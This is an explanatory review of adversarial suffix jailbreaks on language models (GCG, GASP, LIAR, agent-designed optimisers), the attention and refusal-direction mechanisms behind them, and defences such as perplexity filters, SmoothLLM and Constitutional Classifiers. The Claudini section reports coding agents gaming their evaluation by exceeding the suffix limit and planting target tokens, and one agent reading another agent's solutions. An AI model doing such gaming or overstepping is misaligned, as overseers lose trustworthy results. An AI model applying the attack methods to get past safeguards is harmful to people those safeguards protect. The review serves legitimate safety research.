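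A fluent suffix gets past a test for strange text and may escape a human moderator's notice, but it doesn't hide the request that comes before it.

### Sampling many continuations

LIAR (the last row of the table) does hardly any optimisation. It has GPT-2, a small 2019 model without safety training, continue the request many times. It sends each resulting prompt to the target and keeps one that works. This is best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of attempts. The attacker needs no gradients, probabilities or training, and the suffixes are fluent because they are ordinary language model output.

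Whether this is enough depends heavily on the target model. Beetham and colleagues describe LIAR's results as comparable with the best existing attacks, which is fair for Vicuna but not for Llama-2. If every attempt on every request had the same 0.65% chance against Llama-2, 100 attempts per request would succeed on about 48% of requests. The actual figure is 3.9%, or four of 104 requests. A few requests seem to account for nearly all the successes, while GPT-2 rarely or never writes anything that helps with the rest.

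This fits a bound that Beetham and colleagues prove. The gap between LIAR and the best possible suffix generator is at most D/(N − 1), where N is the number of attempts and D measures how much that generator's output differs from GPT-2's. Going from 10 attempts to 100 makes the bound 11 times smaller. But if GPT-2 would almost never generate the suffixes that work, D is very large and the bound guarantees little even with 100 attempts.

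The success rates may also be too high. The judge looked for refusal phrases only in about the first 30 tokens of the reply, and Beetham and colleagues acknowledge that a long continuation can drift from the request. If GPT-2 continues the customer's question with "or, failing that, tell me when you open", the bot can answer helpfully without giving out the recipe.

Sampling many different first attempts does explain most of the success of PAIR, a more elaborate attack. Beetham and colleagues compared PAIR's usual 30 rewriting loops of three rounds each with 90 separate first attempts and no rewriting. Against GPT-3.5, the success rates were 98.8% with rewriting and 92.7% without.

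### Searching a map of readable suffixes

Basani and Zhang (2024), in *GASP*, also use a language model to write fluent candidates, but choose more carefully which ones to try. They first train a generator on readable suffixes written by an uncensored model. For each request, the search then works as follows:

1. The generator writes a set of suffixes, and the software turns each one into a list of numbers from the generator's internal activations. The numbers act as coordinates on a map where similar suffixes lie close together.
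2. A statistical model uses the suffixes tried so far to predict the score of every other point on the map, along with how uncertain each prediction is.
3. The software picks a point that has a high predicted score or is very uncertain, and sends the nearest suffix to the target with the request.
4. A judge model scores the reply on 21 criteria, and the result updates the predictions.

This is Bayesian optimisation, a standard way to search when each test takes substantial resources. The map is used only to choose which existing candidates to query. Basani and Zhang describe the search as exploring a continuous space, but it doesn't turn points on the map into new suffixes. New suffixes come from the next step, in which the generator trains on the results to favour the suffixes that scored best.

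GASP succeeded on 6% to 11% of requests against three Llama models with one try, and on 64% to 71% with ten, according to its own judge. The same judge had guided the search, so these figures may partly reflect suffixes that suit the judge. Under StrongREJECT, an independent judge, the ten-try rates were 31% to 34%, still well above AdvPrompter's 4% to 13% on the same requests. GASP had a smaller advantage or none on other sets of requests. With GASP's judge and ten tries against Llama-2, GASP succeeded on 63% of AdvBench requests and AdvPrompter on 51%. On HarmBench, another standard benchmark, the rates were 38% for GASP and 39% for AdvPrompter.

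GASP needs only black-box access, and Basani and Zhang report success rates of 47% on GPT-4o and 59% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a total cost of $5. Newer models have since replaced these two. There is reasonably good evidence that people find the suffixes readable. In a survey, 52 people, mostly university students, compared prompts from four methods without knowing the source. GASP's were the easiest to read for 79% of them, and 16% chose AdvPrompter's.

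### GCG on larger models

T-GCG was a side experiment in *The Resurgence of GCG*, which mainly reassessed plain GCG on open models of different sizes. The researchers ran the attack ten times for each request, with different random seeds, using AdvBench and a set of GPT-4o-written requests for harmful code.

| Target model | AdvBench, refusal-phrase check | AdvBench, GPT-4o as judge | Harmful code, GPT-4o as judge |
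|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not used | 4.0% | 12.3% |

Success falls steeply as the models get larger, but the three models also come from different developers, who trained them differently. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before it answers, and in the *Faster-GCG* tests reasoning alone cut GCG's success on a 4-billion-parameter model by more than half. The search was also small, with 200 rounds of 100 candidates, less than a tenth of the usual number of tests. A smaller search might reduce success most on harder targets.

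Comparisons within a single model family don't show a clear effect of size. With 20-token suffixes, Mu and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 58% of requests against Llama-2-7B and 74% against Llama-2-13B. Beetham and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction for Vicuna, with 99.1% success against the smaller model and 95.4% against the larger one. These models are old and close in size, so the results don't rule out a decline in success over a wider range of sizes.

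The higher rates for harmful code suggest that a model's robustness also depends on the subject. The researchers argue that a reasoning model checks whether its answer would be harmful, and that harm is harder to recognise in code. They didn't test this explanation, and LLaMA-3.2-1B, which isn't a reasoning model, showed the largest difference.

### Optimisers designed by coding agents

People designed all the methods above. *Claudini* used coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, to design the optimisers that search for suffixes. An agent received the code and scores of the 33 published methods and a fixed compute budget for each test. It then repeatedly read the results so far, wrote a new optimiser, ran it on a cluster and used the score to decide what to try next.

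The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the model classified a harmful message as safe, which would have to happen before a chatbot behind the classifier could answer. The agent developed its optimisers on one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing method succeeded on 47.5% of these, and the best optimisers from two independent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%.

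In the second experiment, the agent developed optimisers on the random-token task with three small models. The researchers then used them unchanged on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which had been trained to resist prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material the model processes for a user. The attack had to make the model output a fixed word instead of doing the user's task. The best optimisers from Opus 4.6 and from another model, Kimi K2.6, succeeded on all 50 tasks, against 82% for the best older method. The older methods had gone through automated tuning, so poor default settings alone don't explain the agents' lead. The experiment measured control of the output and didn't directly test whether the optimisers could elicit harmful answers.

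On the random-token task, however, the two agent-designed optimisers with the best average loss did no better than plain GCG on Llama-2-7B. All the optimisers need white-box access, which *Claudini* gives as one reason the potential for serious misuse is limited.

The researchers found that the agents produced little that was fundamentally new. The agents made most of their progress by combining parts of published methods and adjusting settings, and their few new ideas mainly concerned how to escape when a search gets stuck. They also relied heavily on the library of earlier methods. Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 with the full library but only 2.12 when it started with just GCG, even though it had internet access both times.

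The agents also gamed the test. Late in one run, Claude began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit, searching for random seeds that happened to work well, and starting each search from the previous best suffix. This lowered the loss on the development request but didn't help on new ones. GPT-5.5 found that it could place the target tokens in the starting input, which gave an excellent score without a better optimiser. In another run, GPT-5.5 discovered a Claude agent using the same graphics processors, then read that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped that run and restarted it from an earlier point.

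## Why suffixes work and why some transfer between models

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its response by agreeing to the request. The search doesn't show how the suffix prevents a refusal, or why a suffix optimised for one request or model sometimes works on another. Researchers have studied both questions by measuring and altering the internal computations of open models.

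### Activations, attention and the refusal direction

A model processes text in layers. Each token has an activation, a long list of numbers that starts as the token's embedding and changes at every layer. Attention is the part of a layer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes. The rest of the layer works on each token separately, so a suffix can affect the reply only through attention.

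The model generates the first word of its reply from the activation at the preceding token, which is part of the marker that opens the assistant's turn. This marker is the same for every request, so any information about the request in that activation comes through attention.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded activations at the marker's tokens for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one:

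r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

This gives a candidate direction for each layer and token position. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests and called it the refusal direction.

They then tested the direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. To remove it, they replaced every activation x with x − (x · r̂)r̂, where r̂ is the direction r scaled to length 1. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before this change, and refused far fewer after it. Adding the direction increased refusals, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction helps to cause refusal.

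The direction's meaning is less clear, and Arditi and colleagues say it could represent something like "harm" or "danger". *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models encode harmfulness mainly at the end of the request and refusal at the marker tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal without fully reversing the harmfulness signal, so a model can apparently represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *HARC* (2026) also found that the two directions separate, most clearly in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

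### How a suffix takes over the marker tokens

Arditi and colleagues also examined one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The refusal signal stayed high with the random suffixes but fell to about the level of a harmless request with the adversarial suffix. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the request, but they attended to the adversarial suffix instead when it was present.

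Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied this effect on a much larger scale, with 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B. They measured how much of the attention output at the last marker token came from the suffix:

dominance = (suffix's contribution · total output) / |total output|²

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes scored over 1.5 times as high as other added text, including random words, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. When the attack succeeded, the request contributed very little. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. In the bakery example, the bot's first word would depend mostly on "maple velvet" and hardly at all on the question about the recipe. The bot could still answer the question because later tokens in the reply can attend to it.

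Handwritten jailbreaks can work without such high scores, so jailbreaks in general don't require hijacking. The study doesn't establish whether the readable suffixes written by systems such as AdvPrompter and GASP hijack attention in the same way.

### Blocking and restoring the flow

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether high dominance contributes to a successful attack or is only a side effect of it. They took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the marker tokens in every layer. Nearly all the attacks then failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other tokens, such as the opening words of the reply, stopped the attack only occasionally.

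The blocked attacks still failed when the researchers forced the reply to start with "Sure", so they did not fail simply because the model no longer began with that word. Even when the researchers supplied a full affirmative opening, blocking the route stopped most of the attacks for most suffixes. The suffix therefore does more than produce the opening that GCG optimises for.

The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. The researchers copied the attention outputs at the marker tokens from the successful run into the failed one without changing the prompt. This turned most of the failures into successes.

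However, copying experiments can mislead. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied attacks that supply the opening of the reply. It found that one such copy restored refusal in 100% of cases, but so did copying an average activation from harmless requests, which means the copy had only disrupted the attack. Blocking early attention to the supplied opening raised refusal from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% for a matched control. In the suffix study, the blocking results are stronger evidence than the copying results because the comparison with other routes makes general disruption a less likely explanation.

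### Why some suffixes are universal

Each of the 1,200 suffixes was optimised for a single request, yet most worked on more than 2% of 741 harmful requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) had suggested that strings that work on many inputs exploit general patterns in a model and its training data. Hijacking is a more specific explanation. If a suffix outweighs the request in the computation that determines whether the model refuses, the content of the request matters less.

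Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this on 350 suffixes. A suffix's average dominance correlated with the share of requests it jailbroke, most strongly at layer 20 (0.55). The correlation persisted when they measured dominance only in attacks that the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of successful attacks. Dominance still leaves much of the difference in success between suffixes unexplained.

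They also changed GCG's objective to reward attention from the marker tokens to the suffix. The average share of requests that a suffix jailbroke rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2-2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose only from 35.1% to 38.6%, which is close to the margin of error. So strengthening the hijacking seems to make suffixes more universal, at least on two of the three models.

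Weakening the attention from the user's message to the marker tokens mitigates suffix attacks. For each prompt, the researchers cut the largest 1% of these attention weights to a tenth of their value. The method works without retraining the model or identifying which tokens belong to a suffix.

| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after | Largest drop on two general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
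| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 2.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 1.0 point |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 1.6 points |

The attack success rate fell by more than half on every model, with little loss of general ability. But GCG had optimised these suffixes against the unmodified models. An attacker who knew about the change could optimise against the modified model, so the protection is probably weaker than the table suggests.

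### Pushing an activation away from refusal

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used the refusal direction to study when a suffix works on a request it wasn't optimised for. They compared three quantities:

- **Refusal connectivity** is how far the request's activation points along the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix, a · r.
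- **Suffix push** is how much the suffix reduces that value, a · r − a′ · r, where a′ is the activation with the suffix.
- **Orthogonal shift** is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions, ignoring any movement along r.

To illustrate the definitions, suppose the bakery bot's activation has only two numbers, though real activations have far more. The first measures refusal and the second measures everything else. With r set to (1, 0), the bot refuses whenever the first number is above 2.

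| Message | Activation | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake request alone | (4, 1) | | | Refuses |
| Cake request plus "maple velvet" | (1, 3) | 4 − 1 = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 | Answers |
| Cake request plus "river north" | (3, 6) | 4 − 3 = 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 | Refuses |

"River north" moves the activation further overall, but mostly in a direction that doesn't affect refusal. It might still work on a request with lower refusal connectivity. If the scone request starts at (2.5, 1), a push of 1 lowers the first coordinate to 1.5, and the bot gives the recipe.

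Ball and colleagues generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions on each of four open models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 questions, giving 990,000 combinations per model. They used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of success change with each of three quantities. Each coefficient below is for an increase of one standard deviation in one quantity, with the other two at their averages.

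| Quantity | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

A coefficient c multiplies the odds by exp(c), so Llama-2's coefficient of 3.61 means a 37-fold increase. Because the starting odds were tiny, the estimates imply a rise from about 0.06% to 2% for a typical request and suffix.

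Push had the largest coefficient on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity mattered more. Vicuna answered some of the questions without any suffix, which may partly explain the difference. Orthogonal shift on its own was associated with success on all four models, but the sign of its coefficient varied once the analysis accounted for push. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one predicted success only weakly.

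The first two rows may describe a single effect. The refusal signal left after adding a suffix equals refusal connectivity minus push. If only that remaining signal mattered, connectivity would have a negative coefficient and push a positive one, as they do here. The regression would then mainly show that a model complies when little of its refusal signal is left, but it wouldn't explain how the suffix removes that signal.

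The interventions in this study had small effects. Rewording requests to weaken their refusal signal made them slightly easier to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2. Changing GCG's objective to reward push raised average success on Llama-3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, and rewarding orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%. The strongest settings made the attack worse. These results fit the regression, but choosing the best setting after the fact somewhat inflates the gains.

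### Whether the two accounts fit together

Hijacking and push could be two stages of one process, in which the suffix draws attention away from the request, so less information about harm reaches the marker tokens and the refusal signal there falls. Arditi and colleagues observed both changes together, but only for one suffix on one model. Ben-Tov and colleagues mainly measured how much the suffix contributed to attention, and left its relation to refusal-type directions for future work.

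*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) provides causal evidence that a small number of attention heads can control refusal. Suppressing between 8 and 21 heads, out of hundreds, raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0% to 99.5% on Llama-3 and 83.7% on Llama-2. Suppressing random heads didn't have this effect. Suppressing these specific heads is therefore enough to produce a jailbreak, but real attacks may also work in other ways.

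If GCG works by pushing against the model's refusal signal, strengthening that signal should make the attack harder. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It amplified the refusal direction in Mistral-7B and then ran GCG against the modified model, with gradients that accounted for the change. The new suffixes were no more harmful than those optimised against the plain model.

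*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) identified internal features that appeared during four successful jailbreaks and switched off the three strongest in each. None of the models' replies changed to a refusal. The effect may be spread over many features that can compensate for one another, which would complicate a full explanation, but four attacks are too few to establish this.

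### Transfer to GPT models and Vicuna's training

Most of this evidence concerns suffixes that transfer between requests on a single model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models only for Qwen and Llama-3.2. Suffixes from Llama-3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama-3.2. Push again predicted success from Llama-3.2 to Qwen, but too few suffixes succeeded in the other direction to find any significant relationship.

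An older explanation is that transfer depends on how the source model was trained. Zou and colleagues compared Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's replies to distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Attacks on image classifiers transfer better between distilled models than between independent ones. They proposed testing the idea by training similar imitations of other models, such as Claude.

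In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open models on 10,329 jailbreak prompts of many types. They measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 harmless prompts by checking which prompts had neighbouring activations in each model. The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, but no very similar pair showed weak transfer.

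They then trained three student models on other model families' replies to 52,000 harmless requests. The training data also included the students' own refusals, but none of the other models' responses to harmful requests. The students' internal representations became more similar to those of the models they imitated, and GCG suffixes optimised on the trained students transferred to those models better than suffixes optimised on the students before this training. This is direct evidence that imitating a model's harmless answers can make attacks transfer to it, so Vicuna's training could well have contributed to the results on GPT models.

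Training on a target model's outputs can't be the whole explanation for transfer. The best suffix optimised on Vicuna alone succeeded on 34.3% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 31.7% of requests to Google's PaLM-2, although each prompt had eight chances on PaLM-2. Zou and colleagues also found that suffixes optimised on models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a group of commercial models, but we can't tell from that average whether they worked especially well on Claude, as they should if the explanation is right.

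How a target model learns to refuse may also affect transfer. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GCG suffixes worked on many models without preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. The suffixes did not transfer to Llama-2 or Gemma, which had preference training, and transferred little to GPT-4. They failed to transfer even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2, which seems to count against the explanation that suffixes transfer between similar models. But Angell and colleagues' account requires an attack that is strong on its source model, and these suffixes may have been too weak to test it, since two of the three optimised on both versions together produced no harmful replies from either.

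None of these studies examined the activations of a current frontier model during a suffix attack. The detailed suffix experiments used models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and the largest model in which Arditi and colleagues tested the refusal direction had 72 billion. Recent work such as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still measures the direction in 8-billion-parameter models. Outside researchers can't repeat the measurements on closed models because they can't access the activations. The results may also differ for models that reason before they answer. Hijacking acts on the tokens just before the model starts writing, and a reasoning model can return to the request many times before it refuses or complies.

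## Defences against suffixes and the attacks that test them

A suffix found by GCG usually reads as gibberish and depends on its exact tokens. Many early defences exploited one of these properties, because doing so requires neither retraining the model nor knowing how the suffix works inside it. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the first systematic test in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). They optimised 20-token suffixes on two open chatbots, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, and tried a filter for strange text, two ways of rewriting the message, and extra training. They also measured how each defence affected replies to harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of reply quality.

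### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter blocks messages to whose tokens a language model assigns too low a probability on average. Suppose the customer's question about the lemon cake has eight tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, which gives it a perplexity of 10. Adding two suffix tokens with a probability of 0.00001 each raises the perplexity of the whole message to 63, so a filter with a limit of 50 blocks it.

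If the customer puts 90 more ordinary tokens before the question, the perplexity of the whole message falls to 12 and the suffix passes the filter. A windowed filter catches the suffix because it measures short stretches separately, and the last ten tokens still have a perplexity of 63. Neither filter catches a fluent suffix such as "and list the ingredients".

Jain and colleagues set the limit at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, so the filter flagged none of these requests unless a suffix was added. It stopped at least 99% of GCG prompts on all five models they tested, and the windowed version stopped virtually all of them. However, the basic filter also flagged 6% of harmless instructions and the windowed version flagged 9%, too many for a public chatbot. Jain and colleagues suggest passing flagged messages to another defence instead of rejecting them.

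Harmless text can be improbable for many reasons. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2, and misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar problem with code, web addresses and mathematics. Computation is less of a problem, because a model already calculates these probabilities when it processes a message.

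An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss that GCG minimises. When Jain and colleagues tried this, GCG had difficulty minimising both terms at once. Their best compromise, a ten-token suffix, had an average success rate of 52% but passed the windowed filter only 32% of the time.

Attackers have since found easier ways around the filter. Liao and Sun evaded it by repeating the request or the suffix, and systems such as AdvPrompter and GASP generate readable suffixes. The 2025 revision of *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) described low perplexity as a de facto requirement for attacks. In the Gemini tests, which concerned prompt injection, the filter worked extremely well against an unreadable attack but poorly against a readable one.

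*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) describes a detector that tracks entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. The detector uses the system prompt to establish a normal level, then looks for a sustained rise in the user's message, ignoring isolated spikes such as those a typo might cause.

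### Rewriting the message

GCG keeps a suffix because one exact sequence of tokens gave a low loss, and it doesn't select for suffixes that still work after a small change. Altering a single letter of "velvet" can split the word into several different tokens, giving the model a sequence that GCG never tested. The question about the cake can still be understood after a typo or a rewording because its meaning stays much the same. A defender can therefore alter the whole message, without knowing where the suffix is, and expect to damage the suffix more than the question.

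Jain and colleagues tried two defences that change the target model's input. In the first, GPT-3.5 paraphrased each message before the target model received it. The second, retokenisation, kept the characters the same but randomly split the text into smaller tokens, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing".

| Target model | Suffix attack, no defence | Suffix attack, paraphrased | Suffix attack, retokenised | Direct request, no defence |
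|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 52% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 52% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | not reported | 95% |
| Falcon-7B | 70% | not reported | 78% | 78% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all the benefit of the suffix on Vicuna and Guanaco. It could do little for Alpaca, which already answered almost every direct request. Retokenisation helped less, and it raised Vicuna's compliance with direct requests from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suspect that refusal training works less well on text tokenised in an unfamiliar way.

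Paraphrasing and retokenisation both made ordinary replies worse. Paraphrasing lowered quality by roughly 10% to 15%, partly because the paraphraser, GPT-3.5, sometimes answered an instruction instead of rewording it. Retokenisation reduced Vicuna's AlpacaEval score from 54% to 48%.

Paraphrasing is also vulnerable to an attacker who has the paraphrasing model's weights. Jain and colleagues used GCG to find a text that Llama-2, when asked to paraphrase it, turned into a chosen ten-token adversarial string. This would be harder for an attacker without access to the paraphraser, but Jain and colleagues didn't test how much harder.

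### Voting over damaged copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, measured how fragile suffixes are. For some kinds of random change, altering 10% of a GCG suffix's characters cut its success rate to below 1%. Their defence uses this fragility as follows:

1. Make several copies of the message and randomly change a small percentage of the characters in each one.
2. Run the target model on every copy.
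3. Have a judge decide whether each reply is a jailbreak.
4. Return a reply that agrees with the majority verdict.

The vote makes the defence more reliable than a single altered copy. If each copy has a probability α of defeating the attack, N copies defeat it with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2, rounded up, to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. When α is 0.8, five copies give a 94% chance of stopping the attack and eleven give 99%. Robey and colleagues calculate α by assuming that the attack fails exactly when at least k characters of the suffix change. Their guarantee therefore says nothing about an attack that survives more changes than expected.

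In experiments without the defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests against Vicuna and 51% against Llama-2. With more than six copies and randomly replaced characters, both rates fell below 1%. Two copies with 10% of characters replaced reduced the rates to 14% and 3%. The defence worked less well against PAIR, whose prompts are ordinary prose, and only halved its success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

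Running the model on N copies takes about N times as much computation. Damaging the text also makes the answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama-2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues could avoid the loss on an instruction-following test by using the damaged copies only to detect attacks, then answering the original message if the vote indicated no attack. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces random character changes with rewrites that preserve the meaning, and reports a better balance between robustness and performance.

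GCG can't compute gradients through SmoothLLM's random changes and vote, so Robey and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the defence by optimising suffixes against a differentiable approximation of it. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones. This is useful evidence that SmoothLLM resists one adaptive attack, but an attacker who knew about it would have good reason to replace gibberish suffixes with readable prompts, such as those PAIR generates.

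### Removing the suffix

A filter can try to find the suffix and delete it instead of damaging the whole message. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) uses one small model to divide the message into sentence-like segments and another to classify each one as ordinary text or part of a suffix. The filter deletes the flagged segments and passes on the rest. In the bakery example, it would remove "maple velvet" and leave the bot to refuse the question about the recipe.

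They trained the classifier on about 419,000 suffixes from GCG and the AmpleGCG generators, paired with harmless instructions. In the table, an attack counts as successful if any of 20 suffixes works.

| Target model and suffix generator | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, AmpleGCG | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, AmpleGCG-Plus | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5, AmpleGCG | 92.1% | 16.9% |
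| GPT-4, AmpleGCG-Plus | 18.4% | 3.9% |

The abstract claims a reduction to below 4%, which the GPT-3.5 result contradicts. In one failure on GPT-3.5, the filter left two ordinary-looking words of the suffix, which were enough for a jailbreak. The filter removed the whole suffix from 76.4% of prompts, and 2.9% were left empty because it also deleted the request.

The two models use only 1.7 GB of extra graphics memory and don't slow the target model's generation. Khachaturov and Mullins describe the effect on harmless tasks as minimal, although accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by 5.1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

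The suffixes in the test came from the same family of generators as those in the training data. The filter also did well against two repetition tricks for evading perplexity filters, but Khachaturov and Mullins didn't optimise an attack against it. They acknowledge that it may miss attacks without a recognisable suffix. A suffix that fluently continues the request could be just as hard to separate from it.

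### Training against attacks

Adversarial training adds attacks to a model's training data, along with the responses the model should give. For image classifiers, it is among the strongest known defences, because researchers can generate a new attack at every training step. Jain and colleagues couldn't do this with GCG, which can take hours to produce one suffix. Instead, they used harmful prompts written by people and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to refuse them.

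The training barely reduced the success rate of suffix attacks, which was 96% without the harmful prompts, 96% when the prompts were included from the start, and 95% when the researchers added them in a short second stage. AlpacaEval scores fell from 48.5% to 45.0% when the prompts were included from the start and to 47.4% when they were added later. When the researchers also trained the model away from the harmful answers, it began repeating the same token for almost every prompt. Since the training data contained no optimised suffixes, these results show only that human-written attacks were a poor substitute for them in training.

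Later defences include optimised attacks in training. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three, including Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and Meta-SecAlign, which targets prompt injection. Such training can make a model resist the attacks it has seen without protecting it from new ones. Meta-SecAlign, for example, later failed against the *Claudini* optimisers.

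### Classifiers for requests and replies

A classifier can look for the harmful request or the harmful answer without having to recognise the suffix. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, developed at Anthropic to block questions and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes a defence that starts with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The researchers used a language model to generate examples of both and added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak styles. They then trained one classifier on user messages and another on the model's replies. The reply classifier updates its score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

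In automated tests, the classifier system reduced jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It increased compute by 23.7% and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Human testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, but these increases don't apply to that version, which refused far more harmless requests. The testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that extracts detailed answers to most or all forbidden questions in a field. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though Anthropic has since reported that a bug bounty programme produced one universal jailbreak.

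The latest documented version, by Cunningham and colleagues, first applies a linear probe to every exchange. The probe takes a weighted sum of activations the main model has already computed, so it adds very little computation. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the message and reply together, and the system combines the two scores. About 5.5% of traffic reached this second stage.

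The table compares this version with three others. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Extra compute, relative to the older system | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
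| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in compute are clear, and Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at about 1% of the compute used to run the model. The evidence for greater robustness is less certain. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be luck. Across the three newer systems, testers found eight in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence of an improvement, although the questions and bounties varied.

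Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the latest version without finding a universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the version with two separate classifiers in sequence.

An attacker can optimise a suffix against a classifier as well as against a chatbot. *Claudini*'s optimisers did this to a classifier with public weights. Keeping the weights private denies attackers the gradients needed to repeat the attack directly, but they can still learn by seeing which messages the system blocks.

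### Attackers who know the defence

The perplexity filter stopped nearly every GCG suffix in 2023 but does little against readable ones, so its original success rate applies only to attackers who don't change their method. Adaptive evaluation, a long-standing principle in computer security, assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, designs an attack to defeat it and has plenty of compute. Nasr and colleagues argue that most tests of language-model defences ignore this principle, either by reusing old jailbreak prompts or by running a standard algorithm such as GCG without adapting it.

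Researchers ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Several of the defences target prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. The researchers also tested each defence separately, so the results don't show how well several would work together.

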